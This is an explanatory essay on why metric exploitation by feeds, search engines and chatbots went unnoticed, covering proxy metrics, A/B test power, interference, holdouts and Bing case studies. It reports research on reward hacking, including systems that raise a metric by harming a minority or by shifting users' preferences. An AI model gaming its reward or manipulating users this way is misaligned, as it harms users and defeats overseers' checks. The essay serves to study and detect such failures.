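# Why metric exploitation by deployed learning systems went unnoticed, and whether the same conditions would hide reward hacking by AI agents

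## What metric exploitation is, and four reasons it can escape notice

Metric exploitation means raising a measured quantity in ways that do not serve, or that damage, what the quantity is meant to represent. People sometimes do it on purpose, as when teachers drill pupils for a test instead of teaching the subject. Software that learns from data can do it without anyone intending it. If training rewards the software for raising a number, and some harmful behaviour happens to raise that number, the behaviour becomes more common. Operators of feeds, search engines and chatbots tune their products on what users do, and some of those products have raised their metrics in ways that harmed people. In several cases the harm lasted or spread before anyone stopped it.

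Four explanations recur for why metric exploitation took so long to notice. The harm was spread thinly over many people, the company's charts showed rising averages, nobody could say what would have happened otherwise, and the people who raised the alarm were not on the team that made the decision. All four are plausible, which makes them easy to accept without checking. Developers have begun to train AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, on the outcomes of their real use. The conditions that hid harm in a feed may or may not hide harm from these agents.

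### How a system learns from what people do

Picture an app that plays one short video after another. The company behind it would like viewers to be glad they opened it. Gladness is hard to record for millions of people a day, so the engineers reward the feed for minutes watched. (The app is fictional, and so are its figures.)

The feed learns in a cycle of four steps. The app logs what it showed and how long each person watched. Software scores the log, here by counting minutes. Engineers, or an automatic job they set up, update the model to better predict how many minutes a given viewer will watch a given video. They then redeploy the model, and it picks the videos that fill the next log. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes the same cycle in three stages: collecting data from users, learning a model from the data, and serving the results back to users, which affects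 their later behaviour.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes how a recommender selects items to show a user. A fast filter first narrows perhaps billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model then scores each candidate, typically with a weighted mix of the predicted chances of various user responses and other signals, such as the credibility of the source. The user sees the items with the highest scores. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) writes the score as R(u, i, t), the estimated relevance of item i to user u at time t, and the recommender shows the k items with the highest R. Retraining changes R over time, so what the feed shows a person this week may change how the same video scores for them next week.

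That dependence is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data it next learns from. Suppose the feed happens to show a few more clips that end on a cliffhanger. People stay for the next one, the log fills with long viewing times for cliffhangers, and the next model ranks them higher, though no engineer chose to favour them. Calmer videos are shown less often and so have fewer chances to accumulate viewing time. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues observed from their work at Google that live learning systems often end up influencing their own behaviour, and that such loops are harder to detect when they work gradually. Loops are even harder to detect when they run between two separate systems that affect each other only through users' reactions.

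Harm can also go unnoticed because the people affected stop using the system and no longer appear in its data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a speech recogniser that serves non-native speakers badly. They stop using it, later data come only from native speakers, and the model gets even worse for the people who left. The video feed has the same problem, since a viewer who deletes the app in disgust also drops out of its log.

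### Why companies reward a stand-in

Minutes watched is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Companies have decent reasons for using one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop where experts from 15 online platforms agreed that their companies care most about outcomes over quarters or years. Typical tests last between three days and three months, too short to observe such outcomes directly. Even when a company can observe a goal in time, the effect of a change may be too small to detect easily. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) notes that only very large experiments can detect how the vast majority of changes to a subscription service affect retention. Ordinary use, by contrast, generates data on clicks and viewing times, and according to *Building Human Values into Recommender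 Systems*, there is many orders of magnitude more of it than of data from surveys or paid raters. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) remarks that companies rarely measure what users actually get out of the product.

Most feeds use some form of engagement as a metric, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* defines as behaviour during normal use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation is loose. Milli, Belli and Hardt point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) that a person may reply to an item out of anger, or watch addictive videos out of temptation.

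A proxy can also mislead even when it really does correlate with the goal. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) recounts the standard worry that although people who click more may also buy more, a change that adds click-bait can raise clicks and lower purchases. How often this happens depends on the product. In an archive of 262 past experiments, Provenzano found that proxies that tracked the long-run goal more closely across customers also tended to agree with it better across product changes (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). So a proxy can be a fair guide to most changes and a bad guide to one kind, and a learning system rewarded for raising the proxy may well find that kind. This is one version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

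In reinforcement learning the pressure is explicit. A developer lets a model produce outputs, gives each output a numerical reward, and adjusts the model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. The model's rule for choosing outputs is its policy. For chatbots the reward often comes from a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective, which in words is

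expected reward − β × (distance from a reference model),

where the second term penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point and β sets the size of the penalty. Some developers repeat this training on a model already in release, with rewards they compute from users' recent responses, a practice known as real-time reinforcement learning.

Reward hacking is metric exploitation by a model in training, where the metric is the reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that this holds across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, only if one of the two reward functions is constant. A constant reward is useless as a guide, so nearly every useful proxy is hackable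 in principle. Whether a given training run leads to reward hacking is an empirical question.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a more practical situation, in which a proxy tracks the true reward under some ordinary "base" policy. Optimising the proxy can break this correlation and leave the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. On this account, nobody can recognise reward hacking from the proxy alone. One also needs to estimate the true reward and compare it with the true reward under the base policy.

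### The tools for catching it

An A/B test supplies such a comparison. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes how software splits users at random between a control group, who keep the existing product, and a treatment group, who get the change. Each user stays in the same group on later visits. The estimated effect is the treatment group's mean on some metric minus the control group's. Random assignment matters because heavy viewers differ from light ones in many ways. For example, they may report liking the app more simply because people who like an app use it more. Random assignment spreads people who already like the app evenly over both groups.

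The method has statistical limits, including low power (a poor chance of detecting a real effect) and interference (the treatment group affecting the control group). A test also compares only what the team records. If the video company records only minutes, a change that exploits the metric will pass the test.

Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* describes a holdout as a segment, typically 1–5% of users, that receives none of the new features in some product area while everyone else gets them one after another. Unlike the control group of an A/B test, which dissolves when the test ends, a holdout stays in place, so it can reveal the combined effect of many changes, including changes that each looked good alone. However, users in the holdout miss real improvements, the group may be too small to show slight effects, and its version of the product eventually becomes too old for a meaningful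 comparison.

A slice is a subgroup of users or conversations whose figures an analyst examines separately from the total. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns that a model's overall performance may not reflect its performance on smaller slices, and that a large dataset has too many possible slices for anyone to check them all. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, add that bad slices are hard to find when the data have no labels for the relevant groups. The video company probably stores each viewer's country and type of phone, but it has no column that identifies viewers who cannot stop watching at night.

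### The four conditions, and the traces each should leave

The fictional app has ten million viewers, and a new model raises average viewing from 40 to 41 minutes a day. About four-fifths of the rise comes from 2% of viewers, 200,000 people who struggle to put the phone down at night. Their viewing goes from 60 to 100 minutes a day, and each of them loses 40 minutes of sleep.

Harm is diffuse when it is so small per person, or affects so few people, that overall figures barely change. Here the loss of sleep averaged over all viewers is 48 seconds, which a survey of ordinary size would miss. If diffuseness caused a delay, the record should show competent people examining the right quantity and finding nothing distinguishable from chance. The harm should surface later, through a much larger sample or a study of the people affected. If the harm stood out in routine tests at the time, that counts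 against this explanation, however few people were affected.

An aggregate dashboard displays totals and averages over all users, which managers use to judge whether a product is improving. Unlike diffuseness, which is a property of the harm, this condition concerns how results are reported. In *Fairness through Experimentation*, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), working at LinkedIn, wrote that most experimentation platforms primarily report average effects. They note that a doubling of visits may mean that every user came twice as often, or that some more than quadrupled their visits while others cut back. An analyst at the video company who sorted viewers by how much their minutes had changed would find the 200,000 in an afternoon. If the dashboard hid the harm, launch documents should cite totals, and a later breakdown of data the company already held should show the problem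 plainly. The dashboard was not the cause if reviewers already had that breakdown, or if the harm was too slight to show in any breakdown.

The baseline is missing when nobody has measured or estimated what would have happened without the system or the change. Viewers of the app sleep less than they did two years ago, but in those two years they also bought better phones and a rival app launched. Spotify explains in its guide to experiments that launching a feature and watching the metrics go up is not a controlled experiment, because without randomisation there is no valid counterfactual. The sign of a missing baseline is that people inside the company agree that something is wrong but disagree about whether the product is responsible, and settle the matter only when somebody runs an experiment or switches the feature off. An existing holdout group that already showed the damage would rule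 this explanation out.

The last condition is that warnings came from outside the deciding team, meaning the people with the power to launch, change or withdraw the product. Those outside the team can include the company's own employees, such as a well-being researcher with full access to the data but no say over the launch. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that people outside the company cannot draw a random sample of what happens on a platform and can rarely run experiments there, so they rely on test accounts, users' reports and harmful posts that spread widely.

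If this condition was the cause, the record should contain dated warnings that were right on the main point and came well before any action. It should also show that the deciding team discounted them because of who sent them or what form they took. This explanation is easier to overrate in hindsight than the others, because somebody in a large company has usually warned about almost everything, and the warnings that proved false rarely appear in a lawsuit or a newspaper.

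Several of these conditions can hold at once, as they do in the video app, so finding one in a case proves little. A condition counts as a cause only if the harm would plausibly have been discovered or ended sooner without it.

### Three situations behind the word "unnoticed"

People mean quite different things when they say a harm went unnoticed. One is that nobody saw it. For example, the video company's staff might have no idea that anyone is losing sleep, and have nothing about it in their files until an outside study appears.

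Or someone sees it but has no measurement that the deciding team would accept as a reason to block or reverse a launch. Support staff read messages from exhausted viewers, and a designer recognises the habit in her own family, but they have only anecdotes to set against a chart showing a 2.5% rise in viewing.

Someone may also have measured the harm but failed to stop the launch. For example, an analyst runs the breakdown and presents the 200,000 to the people in charge, who launch anyway. Better instruments would not have prevented this, and it is not always misconduct. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* reports that when a change improves one metric and lowers another, groups inside the company negotiate over whether the gain justifies the loss. Teams may also set guardrails, which are numerical limits on how far later changes may push a metric down. Without a guardrail, people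 have to argue the case against a harm again with each change. Sigerson and colleagues likewise report that launch decisions often rest partly on judgments about benefits and drawbacks that the metrics don't cover. Explaining these cases requires finding out what the decision-makers knew about the harm and what they put ahead of it.

Each real case in the following sections goes under one of these three descriptions, according to the evidence the deciding team had at the time. Some cases move from one description to another, as when a complaint leads to a study and managers then override the study's findings to meet a revenue target. However carefully the cases are sorted, they will make overruled warnings look more common, relative to harms that nobody saw, than they are. This is because an overruled warning leaves slides, emails and sometimes a witness, while a harm that nobody saw leaves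 no record.

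## Calculations of what averages and A/B tests can miss

Each of the four calculations below assumes a harm of known size and derives what an ordinary chart or A/B test would show. All figures are invented unless a sentence names their source. The calculations can show how a harm could go unnoticed and roughly how large it could grow while unnoticed, but not that this happened in any company's product.

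### Averages

Suppose a company can measure exactly what it cares about, the benefit each user gets, on a scale of points. It has no proxy problem at all. A change to the product gives 98% of users 0.05 points more and costs the other 2% one point each. The mean changes by

0.98 × 0.05 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.049 − 0.020 = +0.029.

The chart goes up, and it would still go up if each person in the 2% lost just under 2.45 points, which is 49 times what each other person gained. The example uses 2% because, in experiments, chatbots trained on simulated user feedback have directed harmful behaviour at a minority that small.

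The gains outweigh the losses, so perhaps the company should launch, but that depends on what a point represents. Most people would accept the trade if a point meant a few minutes of boredom, but few would if it meant a mental health crisis. A manager who sees only +0.029 does not know that there are losses to weigh against the gains.

At LinkedIn, Saint-Jacques and colleagues looked for such cases in thousands of experiments. Teams often intended a change to be neutral and confirmed that the average had not moved, although the change had helped some members and hurt others. One attempt to promote a feature did no average damage to the rest of the site but made engagement more unequal, and the company eventually cancelled it. To find these cases the researchers compared the treatment and control groups on the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality from economics:

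A = 1 − [mean of x^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) ÷ (mean of x).

Here x is a user's score on some metric, and ε is how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. The index is zero when everyone has the same score. If a change raises the index by 0.01, a decision-maker with that ε would rather give up 1% of the metric's total than launch the change.

However, the index would not protect the 2% in the fictional product. If everyone starts at 10 points and ε is 0.5, the change raises the index from zero to about 0.00006. This discounts the mean by 0.006%, while the change raises the mean by 0.29%, so this decision-maker would still launch. The index can alert a team to uneven effects, but someone then has to find out who lost and how much. LinkedIn's reviewers did this by comparing groups, such as members in different countries or with stronger and weaker professional networks.

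### Statistical power

Power, the chance that a test detects a real difference, depends partly on the significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm that the experimenter will tolerate. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give 5% and 80% as conventional choices for significance and power. For a metric that is either yes or no for each user, Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the number of users needed in each group as

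n = 2p̄(1 − p̄)(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect, and p̄ is the average of the two groups' rates. The normal-distribution z-values are 1.960 for 5% significance and 0.842 for 80% power, so (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85.

Suppose a new chatbot model raises the share of users who give a thumbs-up from 70% to 71%. With p̄ = 0.705 and δ = 0.01, detecting this change takes n = 2 × 0.705 × 0.295 × 7.85 ÷ 0.0001, or about 33,000 users per group. The same model also raises the share of users who suffer a serious harm from 0.15% to 0.18%. With p̄ = 0.00165 and δ = 0.0003, detecting that change takes n = 2 × 0.00165 × 0.99835 × 7.85 ÷ 0.00000009, or about 287,000 users per group. Detecting the increase in harm takes almost nine times as many users, even though the harm rate rose by a fifth and the approval rate by only a seventieth.

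The table adds two harder versions of the problem. In one, the harm rises by half as much. In the other, the company must find the harm with an automatic detector that catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else.

| What changes (fictional) | Control | Treatment | Users per group for 80% power | Chance of detection with 50,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 70% | 71% | 33,000 | 93% |
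| Rare harm | 0.15% | 0.18% | 287,000 | 21% |
| Rare harm, half the increase | 0.15% | 0.165% | 1.1 million | 9% |
| Rare harm, imperfect detector | 0.62% flagged | 0.64% flagged | 1.7 million | 7% |

With 50,000 users in each group, the company should expect about 75 harmed users in the control group and 90 in the treatment group. Chance alone often produces a gap of 15 between counts that small, so the team will miss the harm about four times in five, though it will very probably see the gain. If the company then launches the change to 100 million users, it will harm 30,000 more people.

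Rates this low matter in real products. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania, and it said such conversations are difficult to detect and measure because they are so rare. *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis*, from the British engineering institution IET, reports the company's figure that 0.15% of roughly 800 million weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. These rates don't show how much of the distress the product caused, but they give a fair idea of how rare an effect a test would have to find.

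The sample sizes above are also on the low side, because the formula assumes independent observations. Companies often assign users to groups but count sessions, and one person's sessions resemble each other. In a worked example by Zhou and colleagues, the standard formula gave a sample size of 1,440 sessions, while a correct calculation gave nearly 4,000. When they applied the corrected method to real data, the required length of a test rose from one week to four.

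A test that finds no significant increase in harm does not show that a change is safe, though a team may read it that way. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), which sets out the decision rule of Spotify's testing platform, notes that failing to find deterioration is strictly no evidence that there was none. For its guardrail metrics, Spotify uses a stricter method called a non-inferiority test, which a change passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than a margin the team chose beforehand. Under the rule in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), a change ships if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail passes, so a team with no guardrails meets the second condition automatically.

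Non-inferiority tests rightly require a team to show that any harm from a change is below a set limit, but they need large samples too. Even if the chatbot model did no harm, a test with 50,000 users per group would give a 95% confidence interval extending about 0.048 percentage points either side of zero, so the team could not rule out harm to 48,000 additional people at full scale. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* reports that experimenters hesitate to use some metrics as guardrails because the required sample is too big. If they apply that reasoning consistently, they will leave out the rarest harms.

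Checking slices of users separately helps a great deal in the first calculation. For a score measured in points, the formula is the same with the variance in place of p̄(1 − p̄). If users' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, confirming the average gain of 0.029 points takes about 467,000 users per group. Detecting the one-point loss takes 393 users per group from the losing slice, which makes up 2% of users, so a group of 20,000 would contain enough of them. An analyst who checks 100 slices at 5% significance should expect about five false alarms, but a threshold a hundred times stricter raises the requirement to only 47,000 users per group. Any test large enough to confirm the gain could therefore easily have exposed the loss, provided the company's data identified the 2%.

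Slicing the data by subgroup helps much less with the rare harm. If all of that harm falls on an at-risk 3% of users, whose rate rises from 5% to 6%, a test needs about 8,200 at-risk users per group. To include that many, it must enrol about 272,000 users per group from the general population, hardly fewer than before. Slicing makes the test much smaller only if the company can recruit at-risk users specifically, for example by running a separate test on people who have already shown signs of trouble.

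Longer tests help when they bring in more people. A test that admits 50,000 new users to each group every week would reach 287,000 per group within six weeks. But Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less. Extra time also does not always add power. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) found that for some metrics at Microsoft, including the number of sessions per user, the confidence interval barely narrowed over a month. The differences between users grew about as fast as the larger sample reduced the noise, so measuring such metrics more precisely requires more users per day.

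A long test might also catch an effect that begins as a gain and turns into a loss. Sigerson and colleagues gathered experts who considered such reversals rare, and their paper cites an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The experts made exceptions for pricing, aggressive monetisation of games, and changes to signals of content quality. The last exception matters here because a feed that exploits its metric may well do so by promoting low-quality content. The Netflix figure also covers only outcomes that the company was already measuring.

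### Interference

Both groups in an A/B test use the same product. Take a social feed whose new ranking rewards angry posts. Seeing more of them costs each treated user 0.1 points. Meanwhile the people who write posts learn that anger pays and write angrier ones, which everybody reads. If the whole user base gets the new ranking, this costs each user another 1.0. Assume that the second cost grows in proportion to the share of users treated, so that

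change in a user's benefit = −0.1 (if treated) − 1.0 × (share of all users treated).

In a test on half the users, the treated group loses 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and the control group loses 0.5, so the measured loss is 0.1. Once everyone has the new ranking, each user has lost 1.1 compared with no launch, eleven times the measured loss. The measured effect can even have the wrong sign. If treated users slightly enjoyed the angry posts and gained 0.1 from them directly, the test would show a gain, but each user would lose 0.9 after the full launch.

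*Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014) describes the general difficulty. Experimenters usually want to measure the effect of treating everyone compared with treating no one, but each person's outcome may depend on who else receives the treatment. A larger sample would only give the company a more precise estimate of 0.1.

Cluster randomisation recovers part of the missing effect. Experimenters divide the network into groups of people who mostly interact with each other and give everyone in a group the same version. Suppose 60% of what a user reads comes from the user's own cluster and the rest from the network at large, and half the clusters get the new ranking. Treated users lose 0.1 directly, 0.6 through their own cluster and 0.2 through the wider network, for a total of 0.9. Control users lose 0.2. The test now measures a loss of 0.7, which is still less than the full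 1.1 but would be much harder to dismiss.

Running both kinds of test can recover the spillover that cluster assignment misses. As *Causal Inference under Network Interference Using a Mixture of Randomized Experiments* (2023) explains, individual assignment estimates the direct effect, and cluster assignment estimates the direct effect plus part of the spillover. In the example, the two estimates differ by 0.6. If the experimenters know that clusters contain 60% of the influence, they can divide that difference by 0.6 to get the full spillover of 1.0. But they need a good map of who influences whom. If writers write for the whole platform and readers everywhere see the result, no division into clusters will isolate the effect.

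Assigning people in clusters also reduces statistical power, because a thousand people assigned as a group provide less independent information than a thousand people assigned separately. Facebook has run many large experiments of this type, and *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) reports that the added noise can outweigh the reduction in bias. It also reports that the relatively few published experiments on interference in social networks generally contain weak evidence for it, perhaps because their estimates are imprecise. The invented ratio of 1.1 to 0.1 should therefore not be taken as typical.

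Interference can also arise when users never affect each other directly, because both versions of a recommender usually learn from a common log. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a new algorithm that leads treated users to engage more with recently published content. The control algorithm then trains on their logged clicks, which changes the control group's recommendations too. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and Peng, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias and reports finding it in a large A/B test on a global recommender system. Training each algorithm only on its own group's data reduces the bias somewhat, but an algorithm trained on a small share of the data may not behave as it would after a full launch.

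### Moving baselines

A team makes twenty releases, each of which lowers some quality of the product by 0.5%. Nobody measures that quality. After twenty releases the product retains

0.995²⁰ = 0.905

of it, a loss of 9.5%. Every A/B test compared a release with the one just before it, so in no test did the two versions differ by more than 0.5%. Twenty is a modest number. Sigerson and colleagues put the count at 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year for platforms with over 10 million monthly users, although many tested changes never launch.

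Measuring quality in each test might not have helped. If quality is a score whose standard deviation is half its mean, detecting a single 0.5% drop takes about 157,000 users per group. All twenty releases would pass a guardrail that tolerates a 1% loss, and larger tests would make them more likely to pass.

The loss is easy to detect if a holdout group stays on the original version. A single comparison then captures the whole 9.5%, so about 430 users per group are enough. With groups that small, a company can ask people how they are doing, or pay someone to read a sample of conversations, instead of relying on clicks. It does have to ask, because the loss would not show up in minutes watched.

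The calculation about interference also applies to holdouts. People in a holdout read the same angry posts as everyone else, so comparing them with other users misses any harm that comes through the shared environment. If the ranking model that serves them keeps retraining on the common log, it will also drift with the rest of the product. A holdout made up of a whole region or community would be more informative but would have less statistical power.

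### Optimising a metric that leaves something out

The calculations so far assumed that the harm existed. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked under what conditions optimising a metric must cause harm. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute requires lowering another. A designer writes a metric that covers only some of the attributes, and an optimiser then raises the metric as far as the limits allow.

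The paper's example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The metric counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 and the other two at 7 (invented values), and that no attribute can fall below zero. The metric is then 2 and true utility is 16. As the optimiser moves resources from the unmeasured attributes to the measured ones, all four reach 5, which raises the metric to 10 and utility to 20, its maximum. The optimiser continues until revenue and engagement quality are both about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The metric and utility are then both about 14.1, which leaves utility lower than at the start.

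Early in that climb, utility rises with the metric. A company that validated the metric then, by surveying users before and after a few changes, would see both rise and might reasonably stop checking. It could not tell from the metric alone when further increases began to lower utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in general that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also proved that optimisation eventually lowers utility to any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second is that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the given level (in mathematical terms, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set). Diminishing returns in every attribute, together with a few technical assumptions,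 are enough to satisfy the second condition. In the numerical example, attributes cannot fall below zero, so the first condition fails and the damage stops at 14.1.

These theorems describe optimisation that continues to the limit, so they do not show that a feed tuned for clicks must ruin its users, or when the harm would occur. Companies can stop before that limit because they change their metrics, abandon projects or run out of ideas. Many products are also far from their resource limits, so a fix that makes pages load faster can improve every attribute at once.

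Other formal models allow milder outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the goal as the metric plus a discrepancy and study what happens as the metric becomes very large. Pushing the metric further can be harmful or merely useless, depending on the tail of the discrepancy, and harm is more likely when extreme values are more common. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case, in which high values of the metric no longer give information about the goal, but the goal still reaches its maximum.

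Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analysed two remedies. One is to forbid the optimiser to change anything the metric omits, which they admit is hard to implement when the list of omissions is long and unknown. The other is to keep revising the metric to cover the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Each step then raises true utility, provided the optimiser wastes nothing and the steps are small relative to the time people take to react. The designer must also be able to see the full state of the world before each revision, including the attributes the metric leaves out, and a company that could easily do that would have had less need of a proxy.

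### Learners that change their own users

A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the second way in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. For example, a recommender may change its users' interests or cause the less predictable users to leave. The incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the learner does not act on it, typically because training rewards only the immediate result.

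The researchers built simple environments to test when the incentive stays hidden. In one, a program repeatedly chooses to "defect" or "cooperate". Defecting adds half a point to the current reward and takes a full point off the next one, so steady cooperation earns 0 per round and steady defection earns −0.5. The researchers trained the program on immediate reward alone, so the intended behaviour is to defect. A program that learns to cooperate is giving up immediate reward to improve its later circumstances, which the training was supposed to prevent.

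Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended. That changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often learned to cooperate, although the reward was the same. The selection step favoured learners that happened to have arranged good circumstances for themselves. One standard algorithm, Q-learning, failed in three of five runs even without the selection step.

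Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in that kind of article, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Over 20 trials, population-based training predicted more accurately than ordinary training, and it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The user base typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, and it caused less at lower accuracy.

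The researchers state that they built the shift into this environment, so the simulation is not evidence that real news feeds change people's interests, or of how much they do. It does support the narrower point that a team can leave the metric alone, change only the training procedure, and get a system that raises the metric by different means, which is awkward for anyone reviewing the product. A company that tests many variants and keeps the winners is also running a kind of selection step, although the experiments did not examine that comparison.

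There is some evidence that a product's effects on its users can persist. Kohavi and colleagues followed users of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, after a 47-day experiment had ended and both groups were back on the same version. Until about the third week, the groups still differed in how often they returned. A group affected by a bug that gave users a very bad experience had not fully recovered after three months. These findings show lasting changes in behaviour, but not that any algorithm had learned to exploit them.

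The obvious countermeasure is to prevent a learner from benefiting from the changes it causes. Krueger and colleagues tried this by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that each faced conditions created by another. Rotation brought results in the simple tests close to normal in most settings, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes comparing a new recommender with a baseline before deployment. Designers would use past interactions to model how preferences change, predict the shift the recommender would cause, and compare it with a shift they consider safe, such as the one that would happen without the system. The method estimated preferences and reactions to new recommenders well in simulation, where the researchers could check its estimates against simulated users whose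 preferences they had set. A real company would have to estimate how people's interests would change without the system, using logs of people its earlier recommenders had already influenced.

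## Experiments run by the platforms themselves

### Bing's bug

Bing once ran an A/B test with a bug that gave users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Microsoft's executives had two main long-term goals for Bing, a larger share of all searches on the market and more revenue per search, and by those goals the broken version looked like a large success. Many teams had incentives to advance the same goals.

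When search results are bad, people search again to find an answer, and they click on more ads because the ads look more relevant by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better criterion for launches, they split the number of queries Bing receives in a month into three factors:

users × sessions per user × queries per session.

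A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An A/B test doesn't measure the number of users, because the experimenters decide how many people enter each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, since they may rise because people need more attempts to finish a task or fall because people give up sooner. Kohavi and colleagues wanted queries per session to go down, provided that people still found what they were looking for. Sessions per user should go up, since satisfied people come back more often, and Bing made this measure a key part of its criterion.

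Queries per user equals sessions per user times queries per session, so it can rise when search results get worse. Suppose bad results make people start 5% fewer sessions but type 17% more queries in each (invented figures). Queries per user then rises by 11% (0.95 × 1.17 ≈ 1.11), even though people are already starting to leave.

Kohavi and colleagues do not recount how anyone found the bug, but several things would have helped Microsoft's engineers recognise the failure. Anyone could type in a query and see that the results were bad. The engineers also had a standard that did not depend on the metrics, that a good search gets a person to the answer quickly, and extra queries plainly conflict with it. The gains were also suspiciously large. In the same paper, Kohavi and colleagues describe a redesign that raised revenue on Microsoft's property site by almost 10% as phenomenal, and report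 that only a third of the ideas the company tested improved the metric they were designed to improve. Kohavi (2016), in *Online Controlled Experiments*, warns that people tend to accept good results and investigate only bad ones, and advises being suspicious of any result that seems too good to be true.

Of the four conditions that might hide a harm, only rising dashboard metrics were clearly present. The damage was obvious, the control group supplied a baseline, and the people who understood the problem were helping to set Bing's launch criterion. Rising averages were not enough to hide this failure, but they might well have hidden a subtler one, such as a ranking model that learned to put the best answer slightly lower and raised queries by 0.3%.

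Comparing results across browsers helped the same engineers recognize a different false success. They had added code that ran whenever someone clicked a search result. It slowed the site slightly, yet recorded clicks went up. Several browsers often cancel the message that reports a click when the user leaves the page, and Safari sometimes lost more than half of these messages. The delay gave more of them time to arrive. Internet Explorer did not cancel them, so a rise that appeared only in other browsers pointed to a change in logging. In another case Kohavi describes, a redesign of Bing's mobile site caused a large drop in sessions per user, and analysts traced it to a missing script on one version of the iPhone's operating system. In both cases, the company already recorded the browser or device data needed to find the problem.

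Bing also began to limit how it pursued revenue. Kohavi describes a rule under which teams agree on the average space for ads on a page and then raise revenue without exceeding it. In one test, described on Bing's blog, adding extra links to ads increased revenue but worsened measures of user engagement. The team compensated by showing fewer ads per query, and the feature then earned tens of millions of dollars a year with a neutral effect on users.

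A serious drawback of sessions per user as a criterion is that it hardly ever changes. Kohavi puts the share of experiments that improve it at 0.02%. At 5% significance, about 2.5% of experiments with no effect will appear to improve it by chance, so there will be more than a hundred false improvements for every real one. Bing therefore has to demand stronger evidence than usual before it accepts a gain as real, and a small loss can easily go undetected.

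### A deliberate loss of quality

In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) deliberately made search results worse to find out how people react to a milder failure. They enrolled 2.2 million users of a large commercial search engine in the United States for 47 days in early 2011. About half got results from an older ranking model, which scored roughly three points lower on a standard measure of relevance.

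Sessions per user rose for the first three days and then fell, and the fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. The early rise may have been noise, although Song and colleagues treat it as real and advise teams not to celebrate too early. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that the first day's estimate has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% range that applies after three weeks, so even a test of two identical versions can seem to show a trend.

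Other measures changed on the first day, so the choice of metric mattered more here than the length of the test. That day, people shown the worse results typed 3.66 different queries per session, against 3.57 in the control group. The success rate, which is the share of queries that led to a click on a result and a stay of more than 30 seconds, fell significantly. A team that rewarded queries would therefore have recorded a gain on day one, even though the success rate had fallen.

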